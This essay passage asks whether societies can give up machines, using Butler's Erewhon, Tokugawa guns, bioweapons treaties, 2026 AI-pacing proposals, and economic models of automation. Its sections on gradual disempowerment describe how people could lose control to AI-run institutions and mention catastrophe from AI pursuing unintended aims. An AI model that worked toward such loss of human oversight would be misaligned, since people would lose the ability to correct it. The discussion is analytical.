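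According to Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, villagers thought of guns as farm tools for most of the period. They used them to frighten or kill animals that damaged crops, and did not turn them on one another. In 1729 the village of Sanbagawa paid a gunsmith to repair 35 guns, seven of which needed new barrels. Before an official inspection in 1839, village officers counted about a hundred guns. People came to see guns clearly as weapons only from the 1840s, when masterless samurai and other armed strangers alarmed the countryside.

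The Japanese therefore kept the gun, but for two centuries they kept to the matchlock, an old kind, while European armies replaced their guns several times. The shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603, had ended the civil wars and allowed little contact with foreign powers. With no serious enemy at home or abroad, its warriors had little reason to improve their weapons.

In the 80,000 Hours interview Dafoe told the older version, in which the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths and paid them not to make guns until the country forgot how. The records contradict this, but Dafoe's larger argument does not depend on it. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He gave the Japanese white flags so that they could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more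 ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan had been free to keep its old weapons as long as stronger countries left it alone, and the sea had helped to keep them away.

### Biological weapons

Governments came closer to really giving up a technology with biological weapons. The United States began to develop them during the Second World War. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme and ordered the stocks destroyed, although field trials at sea had suggested that a single aircraft could infect people over a very large area. America had nuclear weapons, which deterred attack more reliably, and Nixon's advisers pointed out that biological weapons were cheap enough for much poorer countries to copy. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone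 used germs against America, it would reply with nuclear weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the decision to other countries. It forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile these weapons, and more than 180 states have joined. It has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, broke it almost at once by expanding a secret programme while publicly supporting the treaty. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

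In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but proof came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

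The lack of inspections also made it easier to suspect the other side of cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, later recalled that he had assumed the Americans were cheating as well, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and found no programme. Negotiators worked for years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

Despite its scale, the violation did not restart the arms race. The Soviet programme was secret, so it could not frighten other governments into concessions, and the countries it threatened most had nuclear weapons and felt no need to match it. The Soviet Union adopted the technology without gaining the advantage that Dafoe's mechanism requires. The treaty has therefore lasted for half a century with weak protection against cheating, though nobody can be sure how many of its members obey it.

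### Human cloning

Cloning is a harder case for anyone who believes that people always build what they can. In 1996 scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell after 277 attempts. Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned two macaque monkeys by placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. No cloned human is known to have been born.

Laws explain only part of this. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but the 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding, and 34 countries voted no. The United States Congress debated a ban several times without passing one. The low success rate with monkeys is probably a stronger deterrent, because attempts with people would cause many miscarriages and perhaps the deaths of newborns. People who want children also have other ways to have them.

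People use cloning when it gives them a quick advantage over rivals. In 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won his country's most important tournament riding six clones of the same mare. A cloned horse is ready to compete within a few years, but a government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait 25 years to learn whether the children were interested in science.

### The dispute over inevitability

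Butler's philosopher believed that people could stop machines from advancing if they acted soon enough. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) disagree in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, an American company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. In their view, people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, so a company can only hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to bring it about.

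Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, likens this belief to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance whom he will save and whom he will damn. Drago, who co-founded an AI company called Workshop Labs, thinks the belief lets people accelerate a harmful technology without feeling responsible for it. He also argues that someone who thought a result inevitable would not need to recruit engineers to bring it about. This argument is weak, because Barnett and colleagues never say that the timing is fixed, and their stated purpose is to bring the result about sooner.

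Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such coincidences were normal in science, and that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining.

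The examples are good evidence that when people are looking for something and the components exist, more than one of them will find it, but they are weaker evidence about what people decide to look for. Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry and faced the same demand for cheap aluminium. A list of double inventions also leaves out everything nobody tried to make, much as cost records leave out failed products.

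Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found cities on rectangular grids, irrigation, taxes, currency and a professional army, all much like Spain's. Drago replies that Cortés did not find carts. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long, but carried their goods without wheels. Many historians blame the lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

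The Mesoamericans had the idea of the wheel but did not apply it. It is not clear that they refused a large advantage, since a cart may be little use on steep ground and they had no neighbours with better transport. The essay *No True Scotland* collects other surprising gaps of this kind in premodern societies. It concludes that technology can develop along more paths than people assume, but acknowledges the objection that such cases may reveal little about the modern world. That objection has some force, because news of a useful machine now reaches every rival within days.

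The two sides also disagree about substitutes. Barnett and colleagues grant that America nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but say this was easy because coal, gas and dams could do the same job. They regard nuclear weapons as the true test, because nothing else is as powerful, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop the spread. They add that Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, and that smugglers took British machine designs abroad in the early nineteenth century despite an export ban. In the 1990s, the American government tried to restrict strong encryption but gave up within about five years.

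Nuclear weapons support this argument less than they seem to. Nine countries have them, but many more could have built them. Germany and Japan rely on American protection instead of building their own. South Africa made six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and its government no longer feared an invasion. International inspectors confirmed that the bombs were gone. When a weapons programme's staff disperse, some of the unwritten skill that a new programme would need is also lost.

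Drago adds that people can create a substitute where none exists. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal, but governments subsidised them because of climate change, and they became competitive. This is his best example, and it fits Wright's rule, because subsidies for early buyers paid for the experience that later made solar panels cheap. But the change took decades, and it worked because the alternative became as good as what it replaced, so nobody had to give up an advantage permanently.

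Drago wants people to use this method deliberately, developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Dafoe likes the idea and told 80,000 Hours that, in principle, somebody could have invented the seat belt before the car, but he doubts it is often practical. Finding two workable paths that the market has not already taken is so hard that anyone who could do it reliably would make a fortune in business, and a planner would also have to predict where each path leads.

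Drago's most serious objection is that nothing could prove Mechanize wrong. Barnett and colleagues first claim that humanity will develop the same technologies whatever it chooses, but by the end they claim only that it cannot forgo a technology with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They accept cloning as an apparent exception and explain that any competitive benefit would take decades or centuries to arrive. If a technology counts as decisive only when people adopt it, then no technology that people give up can be a counterexample, and the thesis is true by definition.

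The charge holds for the way they argue, but a stricter version of the thesis could avoid it if the advantage were estimated before the outcome was known. By that standard their explanation of cloning is sound, since people already knew in 1997 how long a child takes to grow up. Biological weapons are harder for them to explain. American tests indicated that these weapons were powerful, but the United States gave them up because it had a better weapon and did not want to pioneer one that poorer rivals could copy.

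### When giving up lasts

Airlines gave up Concorde without any ban, because hardly anyone would pay for its speed. Giving up a profitable technology is harder. The best example is the phase-out of CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Because CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production, and later agreed to end it. A small number of companies made most of the world's supply and could develop replacements. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so countries had little to gain by refusing to join.

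The ban on CFCs was also broken. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, when production should have stopped. Using air samples from Korea and Japan, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had apparently kept using it to make foam because it was cheap. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Because CFCs drift round the world, outsiders could detect the violation without entering a factory, whereas the Soviet Union hid a much larger violation, its biological weapons programme, in laboratories for years.

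How much checking an agreement needs depends on the temptation to break it. Nobody inspects hospitals for human clones, or needs to, because a secret clone would give its makers no advantage. A substitute can reduce the temptation, as American protection does for Japan with nuclear weapons. The temptation grows with the number of rivals, because more parties can cheat and each has more reason to suspect the others. The encryption controls failed partly because any programmer with a computer, anywhere, could copy the software.

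A society can therefore give up a machine for a long time if its advantage is small or slow to arrive, or if something else does nearly the same job. If the advantage is large and nothing can replace it, the decision will last only when there are few rivals and they can check on one another. Seclusion from rivals can also sustain the decision for a while, as it did in Japan. In none of these cases did people permanently give up a large, quick and irreplaceable advantage while rivals remained free to take it, so Butler's philosopher was right to fear competition. He was wrong only if he thought that competition would eliminate every inferior machine.

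### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

A much harder attempt began in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies backed him.

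In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed requiring the leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves.

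The plan is helped by having few rivals to coordinate, since only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can train the strongest models. The other conditions are less favourable. Breaking the plan brings a large and quick advantage, and a slower model is a poor substitute for a faster one. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year, which gives a rough idea of the temptation. At that rate, a company that skipped a 90-day wait would gain the equivalent of nearly a halving in cost, and could gain again with each new generation of models.

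Checking would also be difficult, since software leaves no trace in the air. Evaluators inside American laboratories could see whether those companies waited, but they could not check laboratories in China, which is why the July letter asked for an international effort. An American law could hold domestic competitors to the same rule, but foreign ones could ignore it.

Even if the plan succeeds, that would be consistent with the view of Barnett and colleagues, who already concede that people can delay a technology. An AI system would count against their view if several rivals knew how to build it and would profit from it at once, but all of them left it unbuilt for many years.

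## How people come to depend on machines

A population can grow to a size that only a machine can support. People might then be unable to give the machine up, even if every rival did so on the same day. Butler's philosopher sees this danger too, and it would exist even for a country with no rivals.

### Why removing a machine does not restore the past

The philosopher claims that people who lost every machine would die out "in six weeks". But he counts knives, levers and rags of clothing as machines, so his example proves little about engines and shows only that people need tools of some sort, as their ancestors did millions of years before steam. He draws the moderate conclusion that people cannot do without machines altogether and should destroy as many as they can spare.

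The passage on steam in chapter XXV is a better argument, because engines are what he wants to destroy. He writes that reliance on steam has led people to increase and multiply. If they suddenly gave it up, there would be too many of them to return to their earlier life. It would be "as though our population were suddenly doubled" with no extra food, and he expects anarchy. The census counted about 10.5 million people in Great Britain in 1801 and 26 million in 1871, the year before the novel appeared. Steam was only one cause of the growth, but many of the additional people made their living from steam-powered mills, mines and railways. In the novel, the civil war over machinery kills half the Erewhonians, enough to reverse a doubling of the population.

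Synthetic fertiliser is the best modern example. Crops need nitrogen but cannot use the form that makes up most of the air. The Haber–Bosch process, which German chemists developed shortly before the First World War, combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, to make ammonia for fertiliser. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that this fertiliser feeds 48% of the world's people, or about 4 billion of the 8.3 billion alive in 2026. The percentage dates from 2008, and the website assumes that it has not changed. The resulting figure is close to a 2023 estimate by Rosa and Gabrielli of about 3.8 billion people in 2019. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil put the share at about 40% around 2000.

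Without the fertiliser, there would be food for 52 people in every 100. That is 100 ÷ 52 = 1.9 people for each ration, close to the philosopher's doubling. The estimate assumes that people go on farming and eating much as they do now. The land could feed more of them if they ate less meat, wasted less food and planted more beans and clover, whose roots house bacteria that capture nitrogen. But farmers would need years to change over, and people would be short of food in the meantime.

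Sri Lanka tried to give up synthetic fertiliser in a single season. Its government banned imports in the spring of 2021, partly to save foreign currency. The rice harvest fell sharply and the country had to import rice. That November the government lifted the ban for its main crops, though no foreign rival had forced it to.

Electricity feeds people less directly, but a long power failure also kills. Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017. In *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households, which went an average of 84 days without electricity between the storm and the end of the year. The survey implied about 4,600 more deaths than usual, with an uncertainty range of roughly 800 to 8,500. Delayed or interrupted medical care accounted for about a third of the deaths that households reported after the storm. The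 hurricane also cut off roads and water, so the blackout was not the only cause. The island did not collapse into anarchy, but the mainland sent it fuel, food and generators.

Dependence on machines is easier to escape than it looks when people have plenty of time. The philosopher predicts what would happen if machines were withdrawn suddenly, but a population can also shrink slowly. A population stays level when women have about 2.1 children each. Where they have 1.5, each generation is about 29% smaller than the last, and the population halves in two generations, or about sixty years, if nobody moves in.

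People can also replace a machine with something that does the same job. British Railways ended regular steam service in 1968 without causing food shortages, because diesel and electric trains had taken over the work. This doesn't remove the philosopher's worry, since the replacements were better machines. It supports a version of the ratchet premise in which people can give up any particular machine, but not the level of output that keeps them alive.

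### Needing a machine and obeying it

The philosopher thinks that dependence leads to subjection, because "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He points out that people suffer terribly when they stop serving machines, and that many spend their lives tending them. But the same is true of wheat. Farmers have tended it for some ten thousand years, and civilisations would have starved without it, yet wheat does not control people. A city would run out of food within days if its roads closed, but its council can still move a road or lower the speed limit.

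Ruling people requires the power to make them do what the ruler wants, often by threatening to withhold what they need. Dependence makes such a threat effective, but a pipe or a road cannot threaten anyone. In 2022 Russia cut most of its gas deliveries to Europe, and several European fertiliser makers shut plants because gas had become too expensive. The Russian government was trying to use the pipelines to put pressure on Europe.

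*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the aims, the rules and who is in charge. They would be permanently disempowered only if they lost that influence and had no realistic way to get it back. The stokers of 1872 do not meet this description, although some were at the mercy of the engines' owners.

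Dependence makes the test harder to pass. People who would starve without a system cannot credibly threaten to switch it off, so their freedom depends on being able to change how it runs. They can do that only if they still understand it and the people in charge have a reason to listen to them.

### Machines as extra limbs

Only one Erewhonian makes a serious attempt to answer the philosopher. This writer argues that machines are "extra-corporeal limbs" rather than a rival race, and that a human being is a "machinate mammal". On this view, other animals keep their limbs attached, while people leave many of theirs lying around, some of them hundreds of miles away. When a man digs, the spade's handle is an extra bone and its blade a new kind of hand. A leg is just a better wooden leg than anyone can manufacture. A train is a giant's foot that five hundred people can own at once, and a man who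 writes things down carries his memory in a pocket-book.

Butler had published most of this in 1865 in *Lucubratio Ebria*. In the essay, an ape that carried a stick gradually learned to walk upright, then found it could also use the stick as a weapon and a lever. As it handled more things, its mind grew. Butler concludes that people have never existed apart from machines and are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". In his 1901 preface to the novel, he recalls that this view later led him to the theory of inheritance in *Life and Habit* (1877).

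The limb theory explains dependence without treating machines as masters. Losing a leg is a disaster, but that does not mean legs rule people. The theory also rules out machines becoming independent, because a limb can do nothing without a body. But this conclusion follows only from defining machines as limbs. Whether engineers can build a machine that works by itself or reproduces does not depend on whether we call machines limbs or animals.

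The theory that machines are extra limbs has another weakness. A natural limb belongs to the person it is attached to, but most mechanical limbs belong to somebody else, who can take them away. The Erewhonian writer partly recognises this. He ranks people by the horse-power they can command and finds that only millionaires have a complete set of limbs. Bankers can speak across the country in a second, he says, while matter holds back the souls of the poor. He treats this difference as a fact of natural history and thinks the poor are right to revere the rich, as a dog reveres a man. But it could also mean that the poor depend on limbs that the rich control.

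The Erewhonian writer who replies in defence of machines has one serious fear: that they will make the strong and the weak so nearly equal that competition slackens and people of "inferior physique" pass on their weakness. The body might then become "purely rudimentary", like the useless knob on the tobacco pipe, leaving a person who was only soul and mechanism. Butler added this fear for the novel; it is not in the 1865 essay. It depends on outdated Victorian ideas about breeding, and machines and medicine have made people taller and longer-lived. The narrator never says why the country rejected the reply.

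The fear makes more sense for skills, which can fade within one lifetime. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% of the time afterwards. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may explain part of the fall.

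*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, applies the idea to whole institutions. Officials come to regard human judgment as a slow and expensive step and leave it out. Each time, people get less practice at judging, which makes it more reasonable to leave them out again. Eventually people keep their votes and formal authority but can no longer challenge the decisions. Sahoo proposes this mechanism but does not measure it.

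*Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, a 2026 essay, points out that convenience can have a similar effect without AI. Members of a union or club who only pay a monthly fee stop learning how it works and have little influence, even if the rules still give them a vote.

### When institutions no longer need people

The Erewhonians who are content to live under machines expect to be happy only as long as people remain "in any way profitable to the machines". They compare themselves to horses, which later stopped being profitable to their owners. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them.

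*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes what might follow if people lost their usefulness in the same way. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today, both because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. This dependence gives it a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content, even if its leaders care nothing for them.

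AI weakens both kinds of influence if it does the work better and more cheaply. Competition then pushes firms and states to replace people, because those that keep them fall behind. The losses also reinforce one another, because people who earn less have less say in politics, and a state that ignores them will do less to protect their incomes. This can happen without any machine rebelling or wanting power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may still grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs.

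The comparison with rentier states, which rely on income from resources such as oil, gives the argument some evidence. Such governments need little tax from their citizens and tend to answer to them less. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions can outlast some of the pressures that created them. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither.

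The philosopher feared that people could not do without machines, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will be able to do without people. Dependence is safer when it is mutual. Butler wrote in 1863 that humans and machines were each "dependent upon the other for innumerable benefits", and his picture of people as contented servants of machines assumes this mutual dependence.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

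*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 reply, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everybody would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. The people at the top would also be few enough to make a deal, and could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The essay's guess is that the loss of power by all humans, despite well-behaved AI, is about ten times less likely than extreme power for a small group or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

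Kulveit replied in the essay's comments that owning something on paper is not the same as controlling it, and that property lasts only while a state enforces it. His example was British taxes, which a department still collects in the king's name. Medieval kings had a great deal of say over how such revenue was spent, but the modern king does not. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to rule without Parliament's consent and was executed, and James II lost his throne.

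Each of them is right about part of the history. Parliament won its main powers by force, but the rest of the king's influence gradually declined with little violence. No British monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708, though the power to refuse has never been formally abolished. Owners of capital might similarly keep all their legal rights and stop using them, but the British precedent suggests there would be a fight earlier.

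Even if the essay is right that a few people would stay in charge, the outcome would be bad for everyone else. It would resemble the limb theorist's Erewhon, where people control the machines but millionaires own nearly all of them.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, accepts the mechanism but disputes the assumption that institutions serve people fairly well to begin with. It cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites. Later analyses of the same data weaken this evidence, because they found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine questions in ten. If the essay is right, people would have less influence to lose but also less to resist with, and institutions' need for their labour would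 have protected them less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that would slow the process down, and they treat people as onlookers, although workers have resisted machines before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to develop differently, with the European Union, for example, better placed than the United States to cushion job losses.

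He is right that people will probably resist, but his examples show that resistance depends on leverage. The machine-breakers' successes were mostly short-lived, as he acknowledges. The writers won protections because the studios could not yet make their programmes without writers. A strike works by withholding labour that somebody needs, so it would lose its force in the conditions that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People could still vote, riot or refuse to buy, but they would have to act while those in power still had reason to give way.

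## Replacing human tasks one at a time

The forecast of Butler's philosopher, that machines will come to do without human labour, can come true only when machines have taken over every task that keeps them running. Even in a factory where machines do nine tenths of the work, a strike by the people who do the other tenth can stop production.

The philosopher sees machines taking over these tasks one by one. The steam engine already feeds itself and controls its own speed, and he expects it to hear for itself one day. Machines' signals may develop into what Butler calls "a speech as intricate as our own".

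Much of this has happened. Since 1968, trains on London's Victoria line have controlled their own speed using coded signals from the track, and computers can now hold a spoken conversation. But an operator still sits in the cab on the Victoria line to close the doors and deal with faults. Line 1 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since 2012, but it still needs controllers, cleaners and mechanics. Each change leaves fewer tasks for humans. The philosopher concludes that eventually there will be none, but his only reason is that some have already gone.

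### A list that keeps getting shorter

Suppose machines take over half of the remaining human tasks every forty years. Their share of the work would rise from 50% to 75%, then 87.5%, then 93.75%, and would keep rising without ever reaching 100%. Everything the philosopher observes would be true in such a world, but some human labour would always be necessary.

The American record looks a lot like this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how many of the tasks in private business machines have taken over:

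| Year | Tasks that machines do | Tasks left to people | Share of the remaining tasks automated since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 38% |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 32% |

In each period machines took over about a third of the remaining tasks. The figures are rough, because the two economists asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks and judge when each became automated. One of their main results is that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If the true pace of automation were half their estimate, that figure would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

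A defender of the philosopher can point out that a real list of tasks is finite. If 19 tasks out of 100 remain and machines take over 1.7% of those left each year, less than one task will be left after about 170 years. But the length of the list depends on who draws it up. "Driving a train" looked like one task until machines did most of it, and then closing the doors became a separate task. New machines also bring new work, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti leave out this new work by keeping the number of tasks fixed and treating each invention as a new way to do an old task.

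They also assume that there is no "de-automation", so a task that has passed to machines never returns to people. This is the ratchet premise applied to tasks instead of designs. They defend it as plausible over periods of a decade or longer, which seems fair for whole industries, but individual factories do sometimes give tasks back to people. In 2018 Elon Musk admitted that Tesla had automated its car production too much, and said it had removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that didn't work.

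### Why buyers may keep the operator

The philosopher expects people to go on breeding better machines, but buyers have usually wanted machines that suit a human operator. In the 1950s a long-distance airliner might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better instruments replaced the last three, and by the end of the 1980s even the largest new airliners needed only two pilots. They still need two, although autopilots fly most of the route and can land in fog. Regulators insist on the pilots, passengers trust them, and their salaries are a small cost when split among several hundred people, so airlines have little reason to buy an aircraft without a cockpit.

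The savings from automation also shrink as it proceeds. If each step removes half of the remaining labour, the first saves 50% of the original wage bill and the seventh less than 1%. If every step costs about the same to engineer, the next one will eventually cost more than it saves.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task once the wage is high enough to make the machine cheaper. As automation makes an economy richer, the people who do the last few tasks become scarce and expensive, so firms gain more by replacing them. In an earlier paper, Aghion, Jones and Jones trace this idea to the economist William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that the cost of live music kept rising because a string quartet needs as many players as ever. On this view, whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

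The last tasks to be automated tend to be hard because many are exceptions to normal work. The philosopher concedes that a machine "shows badly in a dilemma". He replies that an oyster, too, is adapted only to the emergencies likely to happen to it, and that machines get better at handling surprises every day. Driverless taxis support both points. In December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and taxis belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars could cross junctions with dead lights, and had crossed thousands that day, but that they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff and too many had done so at once.

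### The weavers

The economist James Bessen calculates in *Learning by Doing* (2015) that machines removed about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of coarse cloth in the United States during the nineteenth century. Power looms did the weaving, while weavers replaced empty bobbins and mended broken threads. Later looms changed their own bobbins, so one weaver could tend many more looms.

The remaining 2% set the pace. If a yard once took 100 minutes and now takes 2, a weaver produces 50 times as much in an hour. In general, if machines do a share b of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, output per hour of human work rises to

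1 ÷ (1 − b)

times its old level. With b at 90% that is tenfold, and with b at 99% a hundredfold. Computer scientists know the rule as Amdahl's law, and economists call the remaining human tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. However fast the looms ran, a mill with nobody to mend threads would soon have stopped.

The number of factory weavers in America quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. Machines made cloth so much cheaper that people bought far more of it, and weaving the extra cloth took more workers than the machines replaced. Britain's hand-loom weavers, however, numbered more than 200,000 in the 1820s and had almost disappeared by the 1860s. Once Americans had plenty of cloth, lower prices no longer increased sales much, and in the twentieth century automation and imports cut the number of American textile jobs.

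Bessen later examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that only one, the lift operator, had vanished mainly because of automation. Even there, some of the work passed to passengers, who could press the buttons themselves. Machines had greatly changed many of the other jobs, but people still had some work to do in each.

### What the weak-link model predicts

The 1 ÷ (1 − b) rule assumes that every yard of cloth needs the same amount of each task, but often a little substitution is possible. A mill with very cheap looms, for instance, can leave a few idle with broken threads instead of hiring more workers to mend them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions. At any value below 1, every task remains essential, so output stays finite even with an infinite amount of the others.

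Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. In the simplest version of their model, people begin by doing every task, then machines do a share b of them instantly, and everyone moves to the rest. Output per worker rises to (1 ÷ (1 − b)) raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − σ), which gives these results:

| Share of tasks that machines do instantly | Rise in output, fixed proportions | Rise in output, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
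| 50% | 2-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 27-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | about 720-fold |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Substitution raises the ceiling a great deal, but only the last row removes it.

The price of computing offers some evidence that σ is below 1. The share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could stand in for everything else, that share should have grown. The series ends in the mid-2020s, so it may miss the recent spending on AI.

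Jones and Tonetti also asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken on a new task. They estimate that 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. Weak links soon limited the gains from better machines at the old tasks, so most of the growth came from giving machines more tasks. Butler's philosopher treats improving at a task and taking on new ones as a single process when he presents faster and more accurate engines as a step towards engines that need nobody.

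If AI did all the work that people can do at a computer, with infinite productivity, they calculate that output would rise by less than a fifth. That work is half of all human work and earns about a third of national income. Their calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, which leaves the displaced workers idle. If those workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same formula would give a rise of about 48%.

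Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. In the first, machines eventually do everything. In the second, people always keep 3% of tasks. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, as when machines do 50% of tasks, then 75%, then 87.5%. If machines in general keep improving at their historical pace, growth in all three rises to only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

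At the historical pace of automation, the three futures are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so someone who watched automation advance steadily from 2026 to 2100 would still not know whether the last task would ever be automated. The economists chose the 3% to illustrate a possibility, because they could not determine from the data what happens at the end.

Some critics think the model is too slow. The fastest scenario Jones had presented by July 2026 had growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, while the blog Bayesian Investor (2026) forecast at least 30%, mainly on the expectation that automation will come earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links. The dispute is about speed, and neither forecast depends on whether the very last task is easy or impossible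 to automate.

### Whether people would be missed

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo considers the end of this process. He assumes that a finite amount of computing will eventually be able to do each kind of useful work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay the same size while everything else grows. If only people did some of the bottleneck work, its price would rise without limit as the economy grew, so it would eventually pay to use computers instead, whatever the finite cost. Machines therefore end up doing all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, because the computing needed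 to replace them is worth more elsewhere.

Before this point people and machines multiply each other's output, so a shortage of either limits what they produce together, whereas afterwards their contributions add up. Suppose people and computers each contribute 100 units in one year, and the computers' contribution doubles every two years. Twenty years later the computers contribute 102,400 units and the people still contribute 100, about a tenth of one per cent of the total. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in the world he describes.

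The people in his model are not poor. Their wages equal the value of the computing their work saves, and total wages are at least as high as before, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as they used to. He admits that this argument weakens if the zone has to compete with machines for land or energy. Everyone in such an economy could have a job without machines depending on human labour, because nothing essential would require it.

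By Restrepo's figures, the world is not close to this. He puts the capacity of all computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so all the computers together would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The figure for computers is from 2023, and capacity has grown quickly since.

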